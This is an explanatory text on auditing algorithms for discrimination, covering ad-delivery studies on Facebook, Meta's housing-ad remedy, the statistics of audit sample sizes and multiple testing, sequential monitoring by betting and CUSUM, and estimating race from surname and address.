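To study personalised services, a researcher can create several hundred new accounts, randomly set half to male and half to female, and have a program visit the same websites from each at the same time. The researcher then compares how often the male and female accounts see a certain kind of advertisement. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, a computer reshuffles the gender labels among the accounts thousands of times and counts how often the reshuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. It must assign labels to whole accounts, not to individual advertisements, because the advertisements that one account sees are not independent of each other.

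A study of this kind by Datta and colleagues found that female Google accounts saw fewer advertisements related to high-paying jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) point out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that the study's design could not show why. The employers might have asked Google to show the advertisements to men, other advertisers might have paid more to reach women, or Google's software might have predicted that men were more likely to click. New accounts also lack the years of searches and purchases that shape what real users see, so the gap for real users could be larger or smaller.

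### Buying advertisements on Facebook

Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by placing the advertisements themselves. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements. They targeted different advertisements at the same audience, so their targeting could not explain a difference in who saw each one.

Facebook showed an advertisement for jobs in the lumber industry to an audience that was 90% male and 72% White. The audience for a supermarket cashier advertisement was 85% female, and the audience for one for jobs at taxi companies was 75% Black. These are the most extreme cases, and they don't show how Facebook delivered job advertisements in general.

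The budget alone affected the audience's gender balance. Identical advertisements reached audiences that were more than 55% male when their budgets were very low and less than 45% male when their budgets were high. This would happen if women cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them.

To test whether users' reactions caused the remaining differences in who saw the advertisements, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the advertisements to different audiences depending on the hidden image. Users could not have reacted to an image they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images automatically and predicted who would be interested.

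Facebook could still argue that it was matching jobs with qualified people. If more men than women had experience in the lumber industry, showing a lumber job mostly to men might be lawful. Imana and colleagues answered this by advertising pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different workforces. For example, 98% of Domino's delivery drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The researchers targeted both advertisements at the same audience at the same time. They didn't know how many qualified women were online, but the number was the same for both advertisements. If delivery depended only on who was qualified and online, women would make up the same share of the people who saw each advertisement.

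On Facebook, women made up a larger share of the audience for the Instacart advertisement. The same was true of Netflix's advertisement for software engineers compared with Nvidia's, and of a jeweller's advertisement for sales staff compared with a car dealer's. All nine comparisons, three for each kind of job, showed a statistically significant difference in the same direction as the gender difference between the existing workforces. In these tests, the researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job were still significant, so the advertiser's goal explains only part of the gap.

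Imana and colleagues found no such pattern on LinkedIn, but the evidence there is less conclusive. In one LinkedIn test, women received 233 of the 474 Domino's views for which the researchers could infer gender, or 49%, and 232 of the 426 Instacart views, or 54%. To test a difference between two shares s₁ and s₂, the researchers used

z = (s₁ − s₂)/√(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where s is the combined share and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views. Here z is 1.6 in absolute size, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1 point in the unexpected direction to 12 points in the expected one, so this test alone can't exclude a sizeable skew.

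### The settlement and Meta's remedy

ProPublica showed in 2016 that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans. In June 2022, the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, and settled the case within days. The complaint covered advertisers' targeting options, a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and Facebook's own delivery decisions, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time according to the Justice Department's page on the case. The company also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) for housing advertisements.

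Meta's system compares the people who see an advertisement with the people who could have seen it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. Meta takes everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and works out each group's share of all the advertisement views those people had in the past 30 days, then each group's share of the views of this advertisement. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If men and women each had 50% of all views but 40% and 60% of the views of this advertisement, the variance is (10 + 10)/2, or 10%. Meta would have to move 10% of the advertisement's views from women to men to remove the difference. Meta uses the sex that users report and estimates race from surname and postcode.

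When the variance is too high, the system changes the advertiser's bids. Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an advertisement, and ranks the advertisements by bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score. Suppose an advertisement has a bid of 10, a predicted chance of 0.02 and a quality score of 0.05, for a total of 0.25, and a rival's total is 0.27. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2 for this user, the total rises to 0.29 and the advertisement wins.

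The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements whose variance had to stay within 10% and within 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta met all of them from May to August 2024. These are the results for advertisements with more than 1,000 views:

| Variance | Target share of advertisements | Achieved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sex, at most 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
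| Sex, at most 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, at most 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, at most 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the Justice Department's consent. It recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and tested the calculation on artificial data. It did not place its own ads, so it was unlikely to detect errors in the totals.

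Imana and colleagues also note that the targets count views rather than people. If men and women should get equal shares of views, an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have a variance of zero. The targets also give every advertisement the same weight, whatever its size. Using 32,867 political advertisements as a stand-in, the researchers calculated that Meta could meet the 81% target while exempting the largest advertisements, which had 79% of all views. They don't claim that Meta did this.

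Imana and colleagues then tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical advertisements for products such as shampoo, golf and insurance. They labelled one advertisement in each pair as a housing advertisement to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the racial variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. With the system, it was below 5% in 15 of those pairs. The researchers had to estimate the correct racial shares from the average audience of the advertisements that used the system, which makes the results for those advertisements look closer to the target. The tests are therefore good evidence that the system makes the audiences of different advertisements more alike, but weaker evidence that it makes each audience match the people who could have seen the advertisement.

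Guidehouse receives no data on prices, so its reports could not show that Meta's system made advertising more expensive. With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for a hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement, so equality came partly from showing it to fewer people. An alternative called budget-splitting reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost advertisers less, so the lower reach and higher cost were avoidable.

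Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not require. Imana and colleagues tested this with the hair product. Its audience was 60% to 65% Black without the system, 43% to 44% Black when they labelled the advertisement as housing, and 55% to 60% Black when they labelled it as employment or credit. The test covered one product and three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker.

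The Justice Department said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Guidehouse's report for summer 2024 is the fifth and latest on the department's case page, which dates from January 2025. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system for housing advertisements since the oversight period ended.

### Does publishing the results change products?

Companies sometimes respond faster when a public audit names them. An audit called Gender Shades, led by Joy Buolamwini, tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It found that products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ made most of their errors on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.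 Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women, respectively.

This comparison is good evidence that the publicity mattered, but it isn't a controlled experiment. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, so they could not tell whether those products had also been improving. The named companies also knew how the audit worked and may have improved most on photographs like those it used. Their changes still came much sooner than Meta's.

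### What outside access leaves hidden

A paired test detects unequal treatment but can miss unequal impact. If hiring software penalises gaps in employment, and more women than men have taken time off to care for children, a man and a woman with identical résumés would still get the same score. The harm would appear only in data about real applicants, so audits using internal records remain necessary.

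In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to submit inputs and read outputs (black-box access). With white-box access, an auditor can examine a model's internal calculations, search more effectively for inputs that make it fail, and retrain it to see what it can do. They also want auditors to see documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. In the hospital study, for example, outputs alone could have revealed the gap, but not that it arose because the developer had trained the risk score on costs.

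Karvonen and Marks's work supports the case for white-box access. They found that some models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which have mostly Black students, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. Nobody could tell from the outputs alone whether the models were responding to race or to something else about the colleges. They then used a separate set of prompts to find the pattern of internal activity that distinguished Black from White people, and set it to a neutral midpoint. This greatly reduced the preference for the two colleges, which suggests that the models were responding to race. It also reduced the gaps in the other tests to less than 2.5 points. They could do this only with models whose internal values are public, so for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini they could measure the bias but not remove it this way.

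Outside tests are still needed when an auditor has greater access. Guidehouse had data from Meta that no researcher could get, but independent advertisers, not Guidehouse, found that the remedy raised costs and reached fewer people. Vadlamani and colleagues also argue for a range of auditors, because no single auditor sees the whole system.

Outside tests can be difficult when a platform charges for each query or limits the number of queries. Newer methods need fewer queries because they choose each one based on earlier answers. Suppose an auditor has a list of 1,000 people sorted by income and knows that a lender accepts everyone above some income cut-off. Asking about the person in the middle rules out half of the possible cut-offs, and repeating this on the remaining half finds the right one in about ten queries. The auditor then knows the lender's decision on all 1,000 people and can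 calculate each group's selection rate.

Real systems rarely follow such a simple rule, and an auditor who can reconstruct a company's model could also copy it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method that learns only how the system's decisions differ between groups. The auditor compares people from different groups, uses the results to choose the next comparison, and estimates the largest difference in selection rates between any two groups. The method also identifies the kinds of people for whom the difference is greatest, which a single average would not show. It needs a representative list of people, and the number of queries the theory requires grows with the complexity of the models the operator might be using. In any outside test, the operator may also treat the auditor's queries differently from everyone else's.

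## How many cases does an audit need, and when should monitoring raise an alarm?

An auditor who pays for each query, or asks a caseworker to re-examine each file, has to decide in advance how many cases are enough. An audit with too few cases can miss a large gap between groups, while one with millions will find gaps too small to matter. An operator who monitors a system weekly also risks a false alarm at each check.

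### The sample size for two selection rates

Suppose an auditor draws n people from each of two groups, whose true selection rates are p₁ and p₂. Chance makes the gap in the sample differ from the true gap, typically by about one standard error (SE):

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true rates are equal, this happens by chance in 5% of audits. If they differ, the probability that the test detects it is the test's power, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. In 80% of samples, the observed gap is larger than the true gap minus 0.84 standard errors. For the test to succeed that often, the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Solving for n gives

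n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding.

Detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 40% requires 7.85 × 0.49/0.1², or about 385 people per group. Rates of 10% and 8% require 7.85 × 0.1636/0.02², or about 3,200 per group, and rates of 1% and 0.8% require about 35,000. The impact ratio is 0.8 in all three cases, so the four-fifths rule gives the same result for each.

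An audit just large enough to detect a gap can't measure it precisely. If an auditor examines 385 people per group and observes rates of 50% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.68 to 0.94. The auditor can be fairly sure that the rates differ, but can't tell whether the process passes the four-fifths rule.

By this formula, Amsterdam's welfare pilot was probably too small for its purpose. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, the pilot would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex to detect the 22% excess among women with 80% power. It had about 800 of each, which gave it only a 29% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

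A finding of "no significant difference" is hard to interpret without a confidence interval. If an auditor observes selection rates of 48% and 42% in two groups of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from −4 to 16 percentage points.

### Small groups

The size of the smaller group limits how small a gap an audit can detect. If that group has 200 people and a selection rate of 40%, the standard error of the gap in selection rates is at least 3.5 percentage points, however many people the auditor examines from the other group. The gap must be almost 10 points for the test to have 80% power.

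Comparing error rates takes even more people, because each rate is calculated from only some of them. Detecting a difference between true positive rates of 70% and 60% takes about 353 true cases per group. If only 5% of each group are true cases, the auditor needs correct labels for about 7,000 people per group.

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) shows that an audit can miss a gap between groups because it has too few cases. The study audited models for 16 diseases on artificial patient data, comparing error rates across 15 characteristics such as age, race and income. The largest gap between age groups averaged 11 percentage points but was not statistically significant for any disease. The smallest age group averaged only about 30 true cases, so the audit could not reliably detect gaps smaller than 33 points. The gap by race averaged 27 points and the gap by food security 19, but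 the race gap was significant for only 11 diseases, while the food security gap was significant for all 16, because the smallest racial group had about nine true cases.

Roy and colleagues recommend printing the smallest detectable gap beside each result, but it is only a rough guide. In their audit, 12 of the 15 observed gaps were smaller than that, and 10 of those 12 were still significant for most diseases.

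Very small groups can also produce meaningless gaps. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) measured the largest gap in error rates between any two racial groups for a model trained on the COMPAS data. The test records included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap was 100 percentage points, the largest possible. Excluding groups with fewer than 30 records reduced it to about 30 points. A minimum group size prevents such results but leaves the smallest groups out of the audit. For those groups, an auditor can combine several years of records or read the files one by one.

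### Testing many groups

Each comparison adds a chance of a false finding. If an auditor tests 30 combinations of sex, age and region at the 5% level and the system treats everyone alike, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, assuming the tests are independent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 30 tests, the threshold for each is about 0.17%, and detecting the same gap with the same power takes about twice as many people.

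The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Roy and colleagues used, is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true rates are equal. Suppose ten comparisons give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030, and five values above 0.2. Without correction, an auditor using a threshold of 0.05 reports five findings. The Bonferroni limit is 0.05/10, or 0.005, which leaves two. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the smallest value with 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. The largest value below its limit is the fourth, 0.018, which is compared with 0.020, so the auditor reports four findings.

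The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, which suits an auditor who is about to make a public accusation. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false findings among all findings to 5%, at least when the tests are independent. It suits an auditor who is choosing which groups to investigate further.

### Why weekly checks need different methods

Repeating one test raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many groups does. If an office tests 52 separate weeks of data at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm during the year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Farran (2026) notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any test designed for a fixed sample eventually gives a false alarm if the operator keeps repeating it, even when the model never changes.

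This mistake is common in monitoring software, according to *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026). Companies often have one language model score another's replies and run a new test on the latest scores each time a score arrives. Li's trial of this method at the 5% level raised a false alarm in 75% of score streams in which nothing changed.

An office could apply the Bonferroni correction and test each week at a significance level of 0.05/52, or about 0.1%. But it would have to decide in advance how many checks to make, and each test would not use the evidence from earlier weeks.

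### Testing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that an auditor can check after every case. It works like a game in which a sceptic bets that the system treats two groups differently. The auditor pairs each new case from group B with one from group A. The difference D is 1 if the system flags only the person from B, −1 if it flags only the person from A, and 0 if it treats them alike. The sceptic starts with a wealth of 1, and each pair multiplies that wealth by

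1 + λD,

where λ is the share of the wealth that the sceptic stakes. With λ = 0.2, six pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Whom the system flags | Factor | Sceptic's wealth |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | B only | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | Neither | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | B only | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | A only | 0.8 | 1.15 |
| 5 | Both | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| 6 | B only | 1.2 | 1.38 |

The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the alarm level is 20.

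This works because nobody can expect to make money from a fair game. If the system flags both groups at the same rate, D averages zero and the factor averages 1, so the sceptic's expected wealth stays at 1 however long the game lasts. Suppose the sceptic stops on reaching 20. If more than 5% of audits of fair systems ended this way, those audits alone would raise the average wealth above 20 × 0.05, or 1. The other audits could not bring the average back down, because wealth is never negative. So the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, even if the auditor checks the result after every pair and never stops. This result is called Ville's inequality, and it requires the sceptic to choose each stake before seeing the pair.

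If the system really flags 50% of group B and 40% of group A, a stake of 0.2 makes the wealth grow fastest. To look for a gap in either direction, the sceptic can divide the starting money between two accounts, one betting on each group, and raise an alarm when either has grown 40-fold. By a standard approximation, the alarm comes after about 370 pairs on average, and 80% power requires about 530 pairs. The ordinary test needs 385 people per group for the same power, so being able to check at any time requires about 145 more pairs.

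An auditor doesn't know the best stake beforehand. Chugg and colleagues start the stake at zero and adjust it after each pair, using only earlier results and never staking more than half the wealth. They prove that the expected number of pairs needed to detect a gap grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a gap half as large takes about four times as many.

The researchers tried the betting test on real records, including credit and insurance data, with models that caught different shares of true cases in different groups. For comparison, they reran a conventional test on each new batch of cases. The conventional test gave far more false alarms than intended unless it was corrected for repeated testing, and the corrected version was usually slower than the betting test. The betting test also worked on samples that overrepresented some regions after the researchers weighted the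 cases, but it needed more cases.

### CUSUM and late changes

A betting test with a fixed stake can be slow to detect a gap that opens late. With a stake of 0.2, a win and a loss together multiply the sceptic's wealth by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, so the wealth shrinks while the system is fair. If the system flags 40% of both groups for 1,000 pairs, a single account typically falls to about one 18,000th of its starting value. If the rate for group B then rises to 50%, the account needs about 1,270 more pairs to reach 20 times its starting value, compared with about 300 if the gap had existed from the start. Adjusting the stake as results arrive reduces this loss, because the stake stays near zero while the groups' rates are equal.

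CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids the problem by discarding old evidence of good behaviour. Each month the office takes the observed gap between groups, subtracts the gap it normally expects and a small allowance for noise, and adds the result to a running score. If the score falls below zero, the office resets it to zero:

new score = max(0, old score + observed gap − expected gap − allowance).

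In this invented example, the expected gap is 2 percentage points, the allowance is 1 point and the alarm level is 10:

| Month | Observed gap | Change in score | Score |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | +3 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | +4 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | +3 | 10 |

The alarm sounded in month 6, three months after the gap widened. No month had a gap above 7 points, so a rule that raised an alarm only when one month's gap reached 10 points would have missed the change.

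Resetting to zero makes CUSUM quick to detect a change, but it also means a false alarm will come eventually, because each reset starts the test afresh. Users describe CUSUM by its average run length, the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. If that average is 20 months and every month carries the same risk, the chance of a false alarm is 46% within a year and 95% within five years. A betting test with an alarm level of 20 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less for as long as it runs.

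An office that uses alarms to decide which files to reread can accept a false alarm every 20 months in exchange for noticing changes quickly. A regulator who treats an alarm as evidence that an operator broke the law needs the lifetime guarantee.

Restarting a betting test regularly can help it detect changes that a single-start test misses, but it weakens the guarantee against false alarms. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) compared a single-start test with a rule that starts a new calculation every month. It studied the accuracy, not the fairness, of models that predicted which American homeowners would pay off their mortgages early. The single-start test had at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, while the restarting rule guaranteed only an average of at least 20 months before one. Between January 2016 and August 2025, the single-start test raised no alarm. The restarting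 rule raised one in April 2018, when it detected that the scores of a model left unchanged since 2015 had become less closely related to early repayment.

The single-start test did not necessarily miss anything, because it checked whether the relationship had fallen below a set limit, while the restarting rule checked whether it had changed at all. The restarting rule also gave far fewer false alarms than its guarantee allowed. In simulations of the same 116 months without any change, it gave a false alarm in about 2% of runs for the unchanged model and 4% for a model that Xu retrained every year.

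An operator who resets a betting test after every alarm also loses the lifetime guarantee (*What Changed?*, 2026), because the 5% limit then applies to each period separately. The operator can restore the guarantee by dividing the 5% across periods, with 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The alarm level then rises from 40 to 80 to 160, so each later change takes longer to detect.

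### How the monitors have performed

Most tests of fairness monitors use simulated changes. Narla, for example, corrected models in eight evaluations, covering areas such as lending, criminal justice and education, and then simulated the gap in selection rates drifting 60% of the way back to its original size. A CUSUM monitor added up any amount by which the gap exceeded 11 points (a tolerance of 10 plus an allowance of 1) and raised an alarm when the total passed 10.

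Of 21 combinations of model and evaluation, the monitor flagged nine almost immediately because the correction had never brought the gap below 10 points. It flagged another five after seven or eight steps of drift and never flagged the remaining seven. All five detections of drift came from the same law school data, so the study provides little evidence about other settings. In one of the unflagged combinations, the gap grew from 1 to about 13 points. At 13 points, the excess adds only 2 points per step, so an alarm would have taken about six steps at that level.

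Choosing the alarm level is harder than the formula makes it look. Roy and colleagues based theirs on how much the gap varied over eight initial periods of 1,200 artificial patients each. At their main setting, the monitor gave 27 false alarms and missed eight real changes. These errors depended much more on the set of artificial patients than on the disease, so the researchers conclude that an alarm level tuned on one set of patients may not work for another. Eight periods give only a rough idea of normal variation, so a hospital that copies another hospital's alarm level, or sets its own after a few months, can't be sure how often it will get false alarms.

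*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that show a confidence interval instead of an alarm. One kind of interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at a single moment chosen in advance, while a second, wider kind has a 95% chance of containing it at every moment, including all future ones. Staff who watch a screen and act when the numbers look bad need the second kind.

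The software took an average of 47 millionths of a second to update its estimate of the gap in loan approvals at a simulated bank. But it would have needed about a trillion observations to reduce the margin of error to 10 points, because the monitor had data on only part of the bank's process and had to allow for decisions that depended on a long chain of earlier events. For independent pairs of applicants, a simpler formula in the same paper gives about 740 pairs for an interval with that margin at one chosen moment.

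People can misinterpret even a correct alarm if the measure has changed and the system has not. For example, when a language model judges a chatbot's replies, the scores could fall because the chatbot got worse or because the judge became stricter. To tell these apart, Li keeps a fixed set of replies that people have already scored and has the current judge rescore some of them at regular intervals. Changes in the chatbot cannot affect these old replies, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge. In one experiment, the method detected an update to the judge in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the chatbot. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A method closely related to CUSUM stayed within its false alarm limit in the same study, but when the judge became more lenient, it detected the change only 8%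 of the time.

A benefits office could use the same idea by mixing old files in with new ones and having investigators judge the old ones again. Amsterdam could have used this to test whether investigators had become more willing to clear women and Dutch nationals between the two trials.

### Auditing a model that keeps changing

A thorough audit can take months, and by the time it ends the operator may have replaced the model. Unlike a one-off audit, Chugg and colleagues' test remains valid when the model changes, because it checks whether the two groups' rates are equal throughout, whichever model is in use.

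Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, suggest that the auditor should approve future versions of a model along with the current one. The operator first tells the auditor which models it might switch to. The auditor measures the gap in selection rates between groups for the current model, then identifies which replacements have the same gap. For example, suppose a lender approves 52% of group A and 48% of group B, and names 20 possible replacements. The auditor might approve the six that keep the gap at about 4 points, and the lender could adopt any of those without a new audit.

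An earlier proposal allowed updates only if the new model gave the same answers as the old one on all the audited cases, which left the operator almost no room to change anything. Ajarra and Basu's condition is looser, because many different models can have the same gap. They prove that an auditor can always identify the acceptable models when the operator chooses from a finite list of models, but not when the operator may choose from a family flexible enough to fit any pattern of decisions. A longer list requires a larger sample, since some models will match the current gap in the sample by luck.

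The approval holds only for the population the auditor sampled, so it can become outdated if different people start to apply. Keeping the gap the same also preserves any unfairness in the current model.

### How large a gap should count?

With enough data, almost any gap becomes statistically significant. A test with about 980,000 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 50% and 49.8%, and a national tax office or a popular chatbot has records of far more people than that. An operator that investigated every statistically significant gap would spend most of its time on trivial ones.

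The solution is to set a tolerance and test whether the gap exceeds it. In the betting test, the sceptic's factor becomes 1 + λ(D − ε), where ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 0.2, a pair that the system treats alike now multiplies the wealth by 0.99, so the wealth tends to grow only if the gap is above 5 points. However, detecting that a 10-point gap exceeds a tolerance of 5 points takes roughly four times as many pairs as detecting that it exceeds zero.

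A tolerance in percentage points can hide a large inequality when selection is rare. One of Narla's models predicted that fewer than 4% of borrowers would default. It flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter, but the gap was only 2.4 points, far below the tolerance of 10. A system that flagged 4% of one group and nobody in another would also have passed. An impact ratio would reveal these inequalities, but ratios are unstable when only a few people are selected. An office that selects rarely should therefore set limits on both the percentage-point gap and the ratio.

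### Delayed outcomes

An office can monitor selection rates as soon as it makes decisions, but it must wait for outcomes to monitor errors. Ferrara gives the example of loans, where the lender may not learn for a long time who has defaulted. If a lender makes 500 loans a month, waits a year to record each outcome and needs six months of outcomes to detect a problem, it will have made 9,000 loans before monitoring raises an alarm.

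The lender should follow every loan for the same length of time before counting its outcome. Counting outcomes as soon as they are known would be faster but misleading. Three months after a loan begins, a borrower may already have defaulted, but hardly anyone has finished repaying, so most of the known outcomes are defaults. ProPublica's COMPAS data contained this kind of error. While it waits, the lender can monitor early signs such as missed payments, provided they predict default equally well in each group.

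### What should an alarm trigger?

An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it. Vadlamani and colleagues want operators to intervene when the risk of breaking a fairness or safety requirement passes an acceptable level. They note that operators usually have to correct a deployed system quickly, without time to retrain it. The office should therefore decide in advance who receives the alarm, how soon that person must respond, and whether they can pause the system.

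The response to an alarm can depend on what changed and how strong the evidence is. Xu's monitors distinguish a change in how many people repay early from a change in how well the scores predict who will. Adjusting the overall level of the scores may be enough for the first, which can happen when interest rates fall, but the second calls for a review of the model. Staff might reread a sample of files when the betting wealth reaches 20 and return to the old process when it reaches 100, which has at most a 1% chance of ever happening if the system is fair.

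Software could also respond by itself. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) distinguishes monitoring from enforcement, in which a program intervenes to keep the system fair. A program that enforced equal approval rates might approve the next applicant from group B to close a gap. It would react immediately, but it could raise the same legal problem as separate thresholds for each group. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that only monitors. Users write a fairness rule as a formula, and the tool checks it while the system runs. The paper describes such monitoring as a way to provide the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires.

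Staff who respond to an alarm also need to check more than the number that triggered it. Narla's correction brought the poorest borrowers' rate of predicted default almost level with the richest borrowers' rate, but it did so by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, when only 20% defaulted. A monitor that measured only the ratio of the two rates would have recorded a success, even though a lender that acted on the predictions would have turned away many more people who could repay.

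The operator has an interest in all these choices, since a wide tolerance and a high alarm level mean fewer interruptions. Someone who isn't responsible for the system's savings or sales should approve the settings before monitoring starts and receive the alarms at the same time as the operator.

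## How can fairness be checked when group membership or the correct outcome is unknown?

To compare false positive rates between groups, an auditor must know which group each person belongs to and which decisions were right, but operators often know neither. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't ask taxpayers their race, and it usually learns whether a return was correct only by examining it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues nevertheless estimated that the IRS examined Black taxpayers' returns about three to five times as often as other taxpayers' returns. They estimated race from names and addresses, and investigated the cause of the gap using returns the IRS had selected at random for examination.

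### Asking people, or someone who already knows

Asking people is usually the most accurate way to learn their group, provided they answer. Suppose an office flags 200 of 1,000 applicants from group B. Of the unflagged applicants, 60% state their group, but only 40% of the flagged ones do, because they trust the office less. The records then show 80 flagged applicants out of 560, or 14%, when the real rate is 20%. The office can reduce this problem by asking everyone before it makes a decision and hiding the answers from caseworkers.

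In health care, data on race and ethnicity can also be reported late, and these delays can distort comparisons between groups, according to Evidence for Action's *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, which summarises research by Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues. Managers then have to choose between making a quick estimate and waiting for a more accurate one.

An operator that doesn't want to hold data on people's group membership can use a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office. The operator sends a list of people and decisions. The third party matches it with its own records of ethnicity or disability and returns only the totals for each group, so the operator never learns anyone's group. But the third party learns about the decisions, and people whose records don't match drop out of the comparison.

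### Estimating race from surname and address

When data on people's race or ethnicity is unavailable, US auditors often estimate it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods. According to the audit consultancy ORCAA, the research organisation RAND developed BISG with fairness testing in mind.

Suppose 12% of a country's people are Black, as are 40% of people with a certain surname and 50% of the residents of a certain neighbourhood. As odds, these shares are 0.136, 0.667 and 1. For a person with that surname in that neighbourhood, the method gives

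odds = surname odds × neighbourhood odds ÷ national odds = 0.667 × 1 ÷ 0.136 = 4.9,

which is a probability of 83%. This is higher than both 40% and 50% because each of those is far above the national share, and the method treats them as separate pieces of evidence.

That is correct only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. But relatives often live near each other. If most people with the surname in this neighbourhood belong to one White family, 83% is badly wrong for them. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) notes that Greengard and Gelman have proposed a correction that uses voter files to count how often each surname occurs in each place.

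### How the estimate can create or hide a gap

Even correct probabilities of group membership can lead to a wrong estimate of a disparity. In an invented example, 1,000 people live in North, where 80% belong to group B, and 1,000 live in South, where 20% do. An auditor who knows only where people live assigns each person in North a 0.8 probability of belonging to group B, and each person in South a probability of 0.2.

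The auditor can estimate the gap in investigation rates in two ways. The weighted estimate counts each person in North as 0.8 of a member of group B and 0.2 of a non-member. The straight-line estimate plots investigation rates against the probabilities and extends the line to 0 and 1. The table shows four possible situations, with rates in per cent and gaps in percentage points:

| What affects investigations | North: B / others | South: B / others | True gap | Weighted | Straight line |
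|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neighbourhood only | 10 / 10 | 5 / 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Group only | 10 / 5 | 10 / 5 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Both, in the same direction | 10 / 6 | 8 / 4 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 9 / 14 | 4 / 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

In the first row, the office investigates more people in North, perhaps because incomes are lower there. The straight line attributes the whole neighbourhood effect to group membership, so it exaggerates the gap. In the second row, weighting hides most of a real gap because it spreads group B members' investigations over their neighbours. In the last row, members of group B earn more than their neighbours and face fewer investigations in each place. Both methods report a gap there, although the two groups have equal rates overall.

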